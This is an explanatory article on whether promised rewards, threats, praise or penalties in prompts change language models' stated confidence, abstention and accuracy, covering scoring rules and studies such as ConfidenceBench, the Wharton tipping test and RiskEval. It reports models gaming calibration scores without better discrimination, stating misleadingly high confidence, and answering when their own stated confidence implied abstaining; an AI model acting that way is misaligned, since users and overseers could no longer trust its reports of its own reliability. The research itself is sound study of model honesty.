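# Does promising a language model a reward for accuracy change what it says about its own abilities?

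## Self-assessments, stated rewards and how they are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer can ask the model itself. The reply is a self-assessment, which is anything a model says or shows about whether it can do a task or has answered correctly. Some researchers add a stated reward to the prompt, a promise of points, play money or a penalty depending on how well the model judges itself. Nobody delivers the reward, and the promise does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Experiments are needed to find out whether the promise changes the reply.

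*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions to test how well models judge their own answers. Some questions ask for a particular word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel. A model gets the same question under two prompts. The plain prompt asks it to choose one of four options and give the probability that its choice is right. The second prompt adds one sentence promising ten points if the model correctly judges whether its answer is right.

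Suppose a model answers the plain prompt with option B and 90% confidence. When the prompt also promises a reward, the model might choose a different letter, either because the extra sentence led to more careful reasoning or because a small change in wording can tip a close choice. It might instead keep B but state 60% confidence, or answer "I don't know". Researchers can also measure the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the letter B as it outputs it. They read this directly from the model, not from its reply, and it may stay the same even when the stated confidence falls. An experiment that counts only wrong answers cannot distinguish these cases, since a better answer and a refusal to answer both lower the count.

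### Forms of self-assessment

The written figure is the model's stated confidence, and its meaning depends on when the model writes it. *Position* (2026) describes a prediction made before the attempt, in which the model estimates how well it will do on a question and researchers compare the estimate with its success over repeated tries. ConfidenceBench asks for the answer and the figure together, so the figure applies to that particular answer. If a model gets a question right on six tries out of ten, the best prediction beforehand is 0.6 every time. After an attempt, the model could in principle do better by giving a high figure on the six correct tries and a low one on the rest.

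Other self-assessments are choices rather than numerical estimates of the chance of success. A model can abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", and the share of questions it answers is its coverage. It can stake part of a budget of points on its answer, and the size of the stake stands in for a probability. It can also accept or decline a whole task before trying it, given a fee for success and a penalty for failure. All these choices depend on more than the model's estimate of its chances. Two people who both think they have a 60% chance may bet very different sums, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise treats a model's confidence and the threshold for acting on it as separate inputs to its decision to abstain.

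### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that states 0.9 confidence in each of ten answers but gets only six right is poorly calibrated. Its answers form a single group, so its ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

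If a stated reward then lowers every figure to 0.6, the calibration error falls to 0, which is a perfect score. But a reader still cannot tell which four of the ten replies are wrong, because the right and wrong answers all have the same figure.

The model lacks discrimination, the ability of its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Both answers in every pair received the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5, the value for guessing, before and after the change.

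The table adds two more patterns for the same ten answers. Its last column gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

| Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
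| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 |

The pattern of 0.95 and 0.85 has the worst calibration error in the table, but it separates every right answer from every wrong one. Anyone who noticed this could from then on read 0.95 as "right" and 0.85 as "wrong". A column of identical 0.6s can't be reinterpreted this way, because right and wrong answers get the same figure. Calibration error also ranks those 0.6s above the pattern of 0.9 and 0.1, which is the most useful of the four.

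The Brier score does better here because it responds to both properties. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) splits it in a standard way: a fixed amount for how mixed the outcomes are, plus a term for miscalibration, minus a term for discrimination. If a model gets six out of ten answers right, the fixed amount is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Writing 0.9 for every answer adds 0.3² = 0.09 for miscalibration, and writing 0.6 for every answer adds nothing. So the Brier score, too, can improve from 0.33 to 0.24 without the model separating right answers from wrong ones any better. An experiment on stated rewards therefore needs to report AUROC or a similar measure to provide evidence about self-knowledge.

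This happens outside toy examples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that included a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had started out giving a few high figures most often, and training mostly moved it from one of these to another. On the harder of two mathematics tests, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. If a reward that changed the model's weights could improve calibration without improving discrimination, it would be no surprise for a sentence in a prompt to do the same.

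### Which figure a reward favours

The theory of how to reward honest probabilities comes from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

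The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Let q be the forecaster's true belief that the answer is right and r the figure that the forecaster reports. The expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when r = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.33 if they report 0.9.

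A scoring rule can look just as fair but reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that an answer is right, and earns r points if it is right and 1 − r if it is wrong. More confidence in the truth always earns more, but *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses this linear score as its example of a rule that is not proper. If the forecaster's actual belief is 0.6, the expected score is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r, which rises until r reaches 1. Falsely claiming certainty therefore earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.52 for honestly reporting 0.6.

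The ten-point prompt in the opening example has a related defect. It rewards a correct verdict of "right" or "wrong", so the best verdict is "right" whether the belief is 0.51, 0.6 or 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery class this kind of all-or-nothing score as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report gets the best expected score but an exaggerated one can do equally well.

A promise to "reward accuracy" does not specify what confidence a model should report, because the best figure depends on the scoring rule. If a model believes it has a 0.6 chance of being right, its best report is 0.6 under the Brier score, 1 under the linear score, and anything above 0.5 under the all-or-nothing score. If "accuracy" means only right answers, the reported figure does not affect the reward. A model that raises its stated confidence to 100% after such a promise may be assessing itself badly, or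 it may be responding sensibly to one reading of the offer.

The theory, as Waghmare and Ziegel state it, also assumes a rational forecaster who tries to keep the expected penalty low. Training can roughly substitute for that motive, because it adjusts a model's weights to improve the score. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on a version of the Brier score that applies to confidence written as text. The Llama model's calibration error on HotpotQA, the question set used for training, fell from 0.48 to 0.04. A rule that appears only in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so its effect depends on whether the model, as already trained, acts on what the prompt describes.

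### When answering pays

Where abstaining is allowed, the payoffs imply a cut-off. Let p be the probability that an answer would be right. A right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b, and abstaining earns g. Answering brings p·a − (1 − p)·b on average, and this beats abstaining when it exceeds g. Collecting the terms in p gives p(a + b) > b + g, or

p > (b + g) / (a + b).

The fraction on the right is the answer threshold. If the reward for abstaining equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 1 and there is never a reason to answer.

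Most prompts of this type give one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, so the threshold is b/(1 + b), where b is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so a guess is always worth making. The same is true of any test that counts right answers and treats a blank like a mistake.

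The penalty that matches a given confidence threshold is easy to miscalculate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, uses a prompt that sets a 75% confidence threshold and deducts 3 points for a mistake. The 2025 preprint that supplied the wording gave a penalty of 2 points for the same threshold, but that penalty matches a threshold of 67%.

The same study also sets the 75% threshold with a paraphrase in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the chosen threshold. At τ = 0.75, these payoffs are 0.25, −0.75 and 0. All three schemes are equivalent to someone who computes expected scores. Multiplying the paraphrase's payoffs by four and subtracting three, for example, gives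 1, 0 and −3. If a model abstains more under one version than another, the wording must be the reason, because the incentive is the same.

The ten answers from before show that a threshold rewards discrimination only when the stated figures fall on both sides of it. Suppose the model acts on its stated figures and gets 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that the threshold is 0.75. If it states 0.9 for every answer, it answers everything and scores 6 − 12 = −6. If it states 0.6 for every answer, it always abstains and scores 0, which avoids the four errors but also loses the six right answers and cuts coverage from 100% to 0%. If it states 0.95 for the right answers and 0.85 for the wrong ones, it discriminates perfectly but still answers everything and scores −6, because both figures are above the threshold. If it states 0.9 for the right answers and 0.1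 for the wrong ones, it gives only the six right answers and scores 6.

A drop in errors under a penalty is weak evidence by itself. It should be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answered, and preferably at several penalties, because a single penalty shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below one threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* adds that the rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows p, its own probability of being correct.

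### From 2022 to 2026

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, introduced much of this vocabulary to the study of language models. The researchers worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters (individual weights) and measured self-assessment in two ways. For P(True), they showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to the token "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model to predict, before answering a question, whether it would get it right. They made the training labels by sampling 30 answers to each question and checking them.

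After training on trivia questions alone, the largest model's P(IK) did well on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864, but poorly on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. Its AUROC there was 0.606, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would have scored. Training on the other tasks as well recovered most of the lost performance. For P(True), adding more worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is limited evidence that the models know something about themselves.

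They had first tried training the model to write its P(IK) as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments and switched to a separate numerical output. Written percentages have since become common, largely because the companies that sell the strongest models often do not let outsiders see token probabilities. *Position* reports that models giving such percentages are often overconfident, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make their calibration worse. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats the written figure as a single noisy observation. It also notes that a model can score well on calibration and still make avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

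ConfidenceBench tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On its four-option questions, someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The one human tester, a volunteer with a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105, which is weak evidence of how the models compare with people.

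More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5, whose score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one. The high setting was no better, at 0.121. A stated reward might therefore improve the score only because it prompts the model to reason for longer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the figures may partly reflect the framing of the prompt.

Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask for. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on confidence and on six other scales borrowed from psychology. Effort and ability were usually better than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the standard tasks, the best scale for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. These averages slightly overstate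 the advantage of the other scales, because the best of the seven, chosen after the fact, can never score below confidence. But effort also added information when combined with confidence in a statistical model, and larger models gave lower effort ratings for the same tasks, which should not happen if the ratings described only the task.

The same study also asked for ratings before the attempt and let models abstain. On the hard tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. That rose to 35.2% when the prompt told it to consider its confidence first, and to 39.4% when the prompt told it to consider the effort required. These conditions differed in the instruction to reflect, not in any promised reward, so a prompt that promises points must have a larger effect than such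 an instruction before the effect can be attributed to the points.

Gemini 3.0 Flash rarely abstained. Its abstentions scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of them were warranted with how many errors they caught. Its ratings before the attempt helped predict which tasks it would fail, and were more predictive when it considered effort or ability, but it answered anyway.

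## Tips, threats and praise for better answers

A promised reward might make a model better at the task itself. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and the promise of a tip raises that to 70%. If its average stated confidence also rises from 60% to 70%, its confidence matches its accuracy on average both times. If its accuracy stays at 60%, the same rise in confidence makes it overconfident. A study of how promised rewards affect self-assessment therefore has to measure accuracy as well as stated confidence.

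### Early claims

Researchers have studied emotional prompts and promised tips since at least 2023. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites two early papers. Cheng Li and others reported that emotional phrases can improve a model's answers, and Sondos Bsharat and others studied prompts that promise a tip for a correct answer. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on the All-In podcast that all models "tend to do better if you threaten them", even with physical violence (transcript by The Singju Post). MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* also quotes his example of telling a model that you will kidnap it.

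A later test of emotional phrases found little effect on accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure text to factual questions for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The largest gain came from encouragement written by people, which raised the share of right answers from 91% to 93%. But scores without any emotional text ranged from 89% to 93% across the groups of prompts, a wider spread than any effect, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

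### The Wharton test

In August 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested tips and threats on a much larger scale. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* compared a plain prompt with eight additions to it, including two that promised a tip for a correct answer, one of $1,000 and one of a trillion dollars. Three others made threats in case the answer was wrong, one to punch the model, one to report it to HR and one to kick a puppy. Another said that the question was very important to the user's career. Another was an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials.

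The last and longest prompt cast the model as an expert who desperately needed money for their mother's cancer treatment and was pretending to be an AI. In the story, the expert's predecessor had been killed for not checking their own work, and Wharton would pay the expert $1 billion for doing the job well.

The questions came from two difficult sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field get about 65% of them right. The other set was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per model and prompt on GPQA Diamond and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, in versions dating from July 2024 to April 2025.

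On average, the additions made almost no difference. Testing five models with eight additions gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each question set. Five were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance would produce about two in 40 at the usual 5% threshold, so some additions probably affected some models. But most of the effects were small, and 14 of the 15 involved one of the two Gemini models.

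The exceptions are weak evidence that rewards help. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly ten percentage points, but it combines a billion-dollar payment with an expert role, a dead predecessor and a strong hint to check one's work. If the money had caused this gain, the trillion-dollar tip should have helped at least as much, but Meincke and colleagues report no notable gain from it. The email lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they often replied to it and left the question unanswered, so the drop is not evidence that they had become worse at engineering.

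Accuracy on individual questions changed far more than average accuracy. It rose by 36 percentage points on one GPQA question with one of the additions to the prompt, and fell by 35 on one MMLU-Pro question. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict whether a given prompt would help or hurt on a given question.

Some of this is probably luck. A gain of 36 points is nine more right answers out of 25. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two batches of 25 answers to the same prompt will show a gain that large about once in 130 comparisons, and the GPQA test involved 7,920 comparisons of single questions. Someone who adds a tip to one question and gets a better answer could easily mistake luck for evidence that tips work.

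When researchers score self-assessments, they should compare the confidence a model states under a tip with the answers it gave under that tip. Even if its average accuracy is about the same under the plain prompt, the model may get a particular question right with one prompt and wrong with the other.

### Newer models and other rewards

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, repeated the test of payments on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The economists wanted to know whether people in online experiments could hand their paid tasks to an AI. They gave each model eight such tasks, including adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a table, and ran each task 20 times under each prompt.

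With a neutral prompt, the models got 68.5% of the tasks right. They got 68.1% when told there was no payment and 68.6% when promised $0.50 for each correct answer. When told they were human participants, they got 68.6% both with and without the payment. For most combinations of model and task, the payment changed the score by no more than two answers out of 20, in no consistent direction.

Some tasks could not have shown an improvement, since the models already got every addition right. Others could have, since accuracy was only 25.0% on the sudokus and 27.2% on counting zeros. Several p-values in the published regression tables exceed 1, which is impossible, so the averages and standard errors are a better guide. They are consistent with a gain of about two points from the promised payment, but not with a large one. The researchers also capped each reply at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces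 of words), including any reasoning, so a promise that works by making a model reason for much longer could have had little effect.

A reasoning model can write more or less before it answers, so Belotti and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that a model has no effort to hold back because each query triggers a fixed computation. In an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, a plain request to try hard also improved the results considerably. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Three language models then judged the texts in pairs without seeing the prompts. When one prompt in a pair ended with an appeal to perform well, its text won 76.8% of the comparisons that were not ties. The judges tended to favour longer texts, and the appeal made essays, abstracts and reports longer, so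 length may account for part of this. But a separate model also rated the translations as more fluent and the arguments in the essays as deeper when the prompt included the appeal.

Promised outcomes had no such effect, even when Zhou and Ackerman based them on the model's own preferences. One objection to the tipping experiments is that a language model has no use for money. Zhou and Ackerman therefore first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another from a terminal illness. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside as a check. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition.

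Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason first made no difference on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

Asking a model to try hard can improve its work even without a reward, so researchers have to compare a prompt that offers payment with one that makes the same appeal but offers no money. Belotti and colleagues did this by asking the model to be as accurate as possible in all five of their prompts and offering payment in only two.

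Promising a reward can also change what a model says about itself without reliably changing its work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation for a wide range of tasks from 0 to 100. Telling the models that success would earn $1,000 raised their ratings. Some models also did modestly better work, as judged by a language model, but others did not. Motivation differs from confidence in an answer, so this is only a parallel, but the pattern would mislead a researcher who recorded the self-reports and never checked the work.

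Discouragement had a more consistent effect. Telling a model that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard lowered its reported motivation, effort and quality. This wording is close to an instruction to do less. The threat of losing money also had a larger effect than the promise of gaining it in four of the five models, and it reliably made the replies longer.

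### Praise for caution or for confidence

The experiments so far mostly count right answers or compare finished texts. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) looked at how a promise of praise changes the kind of mistakes a model makes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, problems with exact answers, such as converting numbers between bases or finding the day of the week for a date. One prompt praised caution and rewarded the model for hedging when it was uncertain, while the other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. At each of two reasoning settings, medium and high, the model attempted the same 24 problems with both prompts.

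A program compared each final answer with the correct one and searched the reply for hedging words such as "might", "unsure" and "probably". It classed a wrong answer as confident if the reply contained neither a hedge nor a refusal.

| Measure | Praise for caution | Praise for confident brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, medium reasoning | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Accuracy, high reasoning | 0.792 | 0.667 |
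| Share of replies with hedging | 0.125–0.167 | 0.042 |
| Wrong-but-confident replies | 4 | 8 |

Ahmed and colleagues ask whether such wording changes a model's ability or only its decision threshold, which is how sure it must be to answer without hedging. Suppose a model answers 24 problems without hedging and gets 15 right. If praise for caution improves its arithmetic, it will get more than 15 right. If praise only raises the threshold, it will still get 15 right and nine wrong, but it will add "probably" to some of the nine, which will then no longer count as confident errors. It may also hedge some of its right answers.

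The medium setting fits the second description. The model got 15 problems right under both prompts and hedged more often when the prompt praised caution. At the high setting it got 19 right when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model also wrote about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning under the cautious prompt, so any real gain might have come from the extra reasoning. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the praise changed the mix of errors more than the underlying ability. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on one model and 24 attempts per condition.

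The halving of confident errors is even weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because it does not show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. That would require the model to hedge mainly on wrong answers, but the researchers separated hedged from unhedged answers only among the wrong ones. The prompts also told the model what style to adopt, so the instruction to hedge may have mattered more than the praise for hedging.

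In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three much newer models in October 2026, and one showed a similar shift in willingness to answer. The models had to label a person's occupation, age, country and gender using only a short text. Some texts gave none of this information but named a celebrity, for example by saying that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. For these texts, the valid label was "cannot determine".

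Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation for 17.0% of the famous names and for none of the invented names used as a control. Wang and Song then added a single sentence to the prompt. A warning that the project would remove annotators with low accuracy raised the gap between famous and invented names from 17.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and an offer of a bonus for every specific label raised it to 29.3.

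The warning asked for accuracy but produced more invalid labels, probably because "accurate" could mean either true of the celebrity or supported by the text. Under the warning, 97.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity. The warning made GPT-5.6 Luna answer more readily when it should have abstained, but it doesn't seem to have affected the model's ability to read the text. When a text gave the person a different occupation from the celebrity's, the model almost never answered from memory, whichever sentence the prompt contained.

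In the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, neither sentence changed the gap by more than 0.1 points. Their gender labels changed somewhat, but not always in the direction the offer rewarded. The bonus for specific labels raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's abstention rate on gender from 86.3% under the standard prompt to 92.9%.

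## Penalties for wrong answers and the confidence models state

Unlike a prompt that just praises caution, a numerical penalty for wrong answers specifies how cautious to be, because it implies a minimum confidence for answering. If the model also states its confidence in each answer, researchers can check whether the penalty changes the stated confidence and whether the model abstains when it is below that minimum.

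Ideally, a larger penalty for wrong answers would change whether a model chooses to answer but not the confidence it states, because the penalty doesn't make a wrong answer more likely. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a diagnosis is 70% likely has no reason to revise that estimate on learning that the treatment is dangerous, but may well order another test before prescribing it.

### The RiskEval test

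Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, called RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Their prompt asks the model to act as a careful expert test-taker who gets 1 point for a correct answer, loses a stated number of points for an incorrect one and gets 0 for replying "ABSTAIN". It then asks for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence level. Between runs, the researchers changed only the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. This moves the answer threshold from 9% to 99%, but the prompt never mentions a threshold, so the model has to work it out.

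RiskEval tests whether a penalty for wrong answers changes the confidence a model states. It does not test whether a reward for accurate confidence would make that confidence more accurate, because stated confidence does not affect the score.

The questions came from three sets of very different difficulty. Most of the tested models usually got the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) wrong, and they nearly always got the school mathematics problems in GSM8K right. The researchers used 128 questions from each of these sets, along with all of GPQA Diamond, the science questions from the Wharton test. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which they ran both with and without extended reasoning.

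The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On HLE, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 68.7% across all penalties and 67.0% across penalties of 10 or more, and no other model's average differed by more. The largest difference was 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 points on GSM8K. These comparisons somewhat understate any change, because the overall averages include the high penalties, but Wang and colleagues also found flat curves when they plotted confidence against the penalty. The models' self-assessments became neither better nor worse, even with a penalty of 100 points. Calibration error and the Brier score were stable, as was a measure of how accurate the remaining answers are after the least confident ones are discarded.

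Abstention hardly rose either, and here the lack of change was costly. Suppose a model is 67% confident in an answer, which was GPT-5-mini's average on HLE, and the penalty is 10. The threshold is 10/11, or 0.909, and answering earns on average

0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 10 = 0.67 − 3.3 = −2.63 points.

Abstaining earns 0, so a model should abstain when its expected score for answering is negative, but models usually answered anyway. Across penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the best choice given its stated confidence on only 25.6% of HLE questions.

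GPT-5-nano's results on GPQA Diamond are an even clearer case. At the high penalties, its stated confidence averaged 67.5% and was fairly accurate, with a calibration error of only 0.089. Given that confidence, the model should have abstained on almost every question, but its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 0.5% of the time.

The researchers also tried a more explicit prompt, which told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough, to avoid the penalty. The models abstained about as often as before, and about the same share of their decisions agreed with their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, which simple changes to the prompt cannot easily override. However, the prompt did not say how much confidence was enough, which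 left the hardest part of the decision to the models.

### Applying the threshold from outside

A program can make the decision instead, replacing the model's answer with an abstention if the model's stated confidence is below the threshold for the current penalty. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored this way.

To compare results at different penalties, they divided the average points per question by one plus the penalty. At a penalty of 10, a wrong answer scores −0.91, a right answer 0.09 and an abstention 0. The table gives some of their averages for penalties of 10 or more.

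| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Decisions matching the threshold | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, HLE | 67.0% | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano, HLE | 50.6% | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HLE | 88.8% | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 85.9% | 16.0% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
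| GPT-5-nano, GPQA Diamond | 67.5% | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-nano, GSM8K | 81.1% | 2.1% | 0.005 | 0.002 |

GPT-5-nano's score on HLE rises from −0.688 to −0.004 with the outside rule, but abstaining on every question would have scored 0. The model's confidence was so rarely above the threshold that the rule abstained on nearly every question. The gain shows that GPT-5-nano answered far too often, but it is little evidence of whether the model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

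On HLE, all ten models would have scored below 0 with the outside threshold at these penalties, because they were too often wrong when they stated very high confidence. GPT-4.1-mini is an extreme example, with an average confidence of 90.7% and a calibration error of 0.841. Discarding its least confident answers hardly helped. The accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, was about 5%. The researchers say the models often know that they might be wrong but fail to act on it. This description fits GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond much better than it fits GPT-4.1-mini on HLE, where the stated confidence was so inaccurate that acting on it would still have lost points.

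### Payoffs that make guessing worthwhile

RiskEval varies the penalty for a wrong answer but always gives 1 point for a right one. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) varies both scores, so that some of its payoffs reward caution and others reward guessing. It uses four-option questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and the main GPQA set, which is larger than the Diamond selection. The prompt lists the points for a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a refusal, which always scores 0. It tells the model to score as high as possible and either answer with A, B, C or D, or refuse with N.

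The main experiments used four pairs of payoffs. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, written (1, −8), the threshold is 8/9, or 89%. It is 80% for (1, −4), 20% for (4, −1) and 11% for (8, −1). A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so under the last two pairs a model should answer even if it can only guess. At (4, −1), for example, a blind guess earns 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average.

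For GPQA, the researchers added two extreme cases. At (1, 0), a wrong answer carries no penalty. At (0, −1), even a right answer earns no points, so the best policy is to refuse every question. The table shows how often three models refused, according to a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*.

| Payoffs (right, wrong) | Answer threshold | Average from a blind guess | GPT-4o refused | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused | Gemini 1.5 Pro refused |
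|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0% | 0.25 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| (8, −1) | 11% | 1.25 | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| (4, −1) | 20% | 0.25 | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| (1, −4) | 80% | −2.75 | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| (1, −8) | 89% | −5.75 | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| (0, −1) | 100% | −0.75 | 7% | 42% | 6% |

Refusals rise from the top of the table to the bottom, so the payoffs had some effect. But the models still refused a few questions when a guess could only help them. Their far larger error was to answer most questions even when answering could only lower their score. At (0, −1), for example, GPT-4o answered 93% of the questions.

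Telling models the payoffs improved their scores under high penalties, but only slightly. Wu and colleagues tested six models with the prompt above and with a plain one that mentioned neither payoffs nor refusal. At (1, −4) and (1, −8), models scored higher with the payoff prompt in 34 of the 36 combinations of model, question set and penalty. But at (1, −8) on GPQA, it raised the average only from −3.66 to −3.47 points per question, while refusing every question would have scored 0.

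### Splitting the decision into steps

A model could fail at this task because it cannot calculate an expected score. To test that, the researchers replaced the science questions with a pure gamble in which one of four closed boxes holds a prize. The model can open a box or decline, with the same payoffs as before. The researchers wrote 100 versions of this puzzle, with doors, curtains or playing cards in place of boxes.

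The same three models now nearly always made the right choice. They declined 93% to 100% of the time when opening a box would lose points on average, and at most 8% of the time when it would gain them. The researchers read 100 of the models' replies to each kind of task and found an explicit expected-value calculation in 95 replies to the gamble but in only 4 replies to the exam questions, and all four of those were correct.

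In the other 96, the models decided by something more like intuition. In one reply, a model put its confidence at 95% but reasoned that the 8 points it could lose for a mistake outweighed the potential gain. It would have gained 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average by answering, so skipping the calculation can also make a model too cautious.

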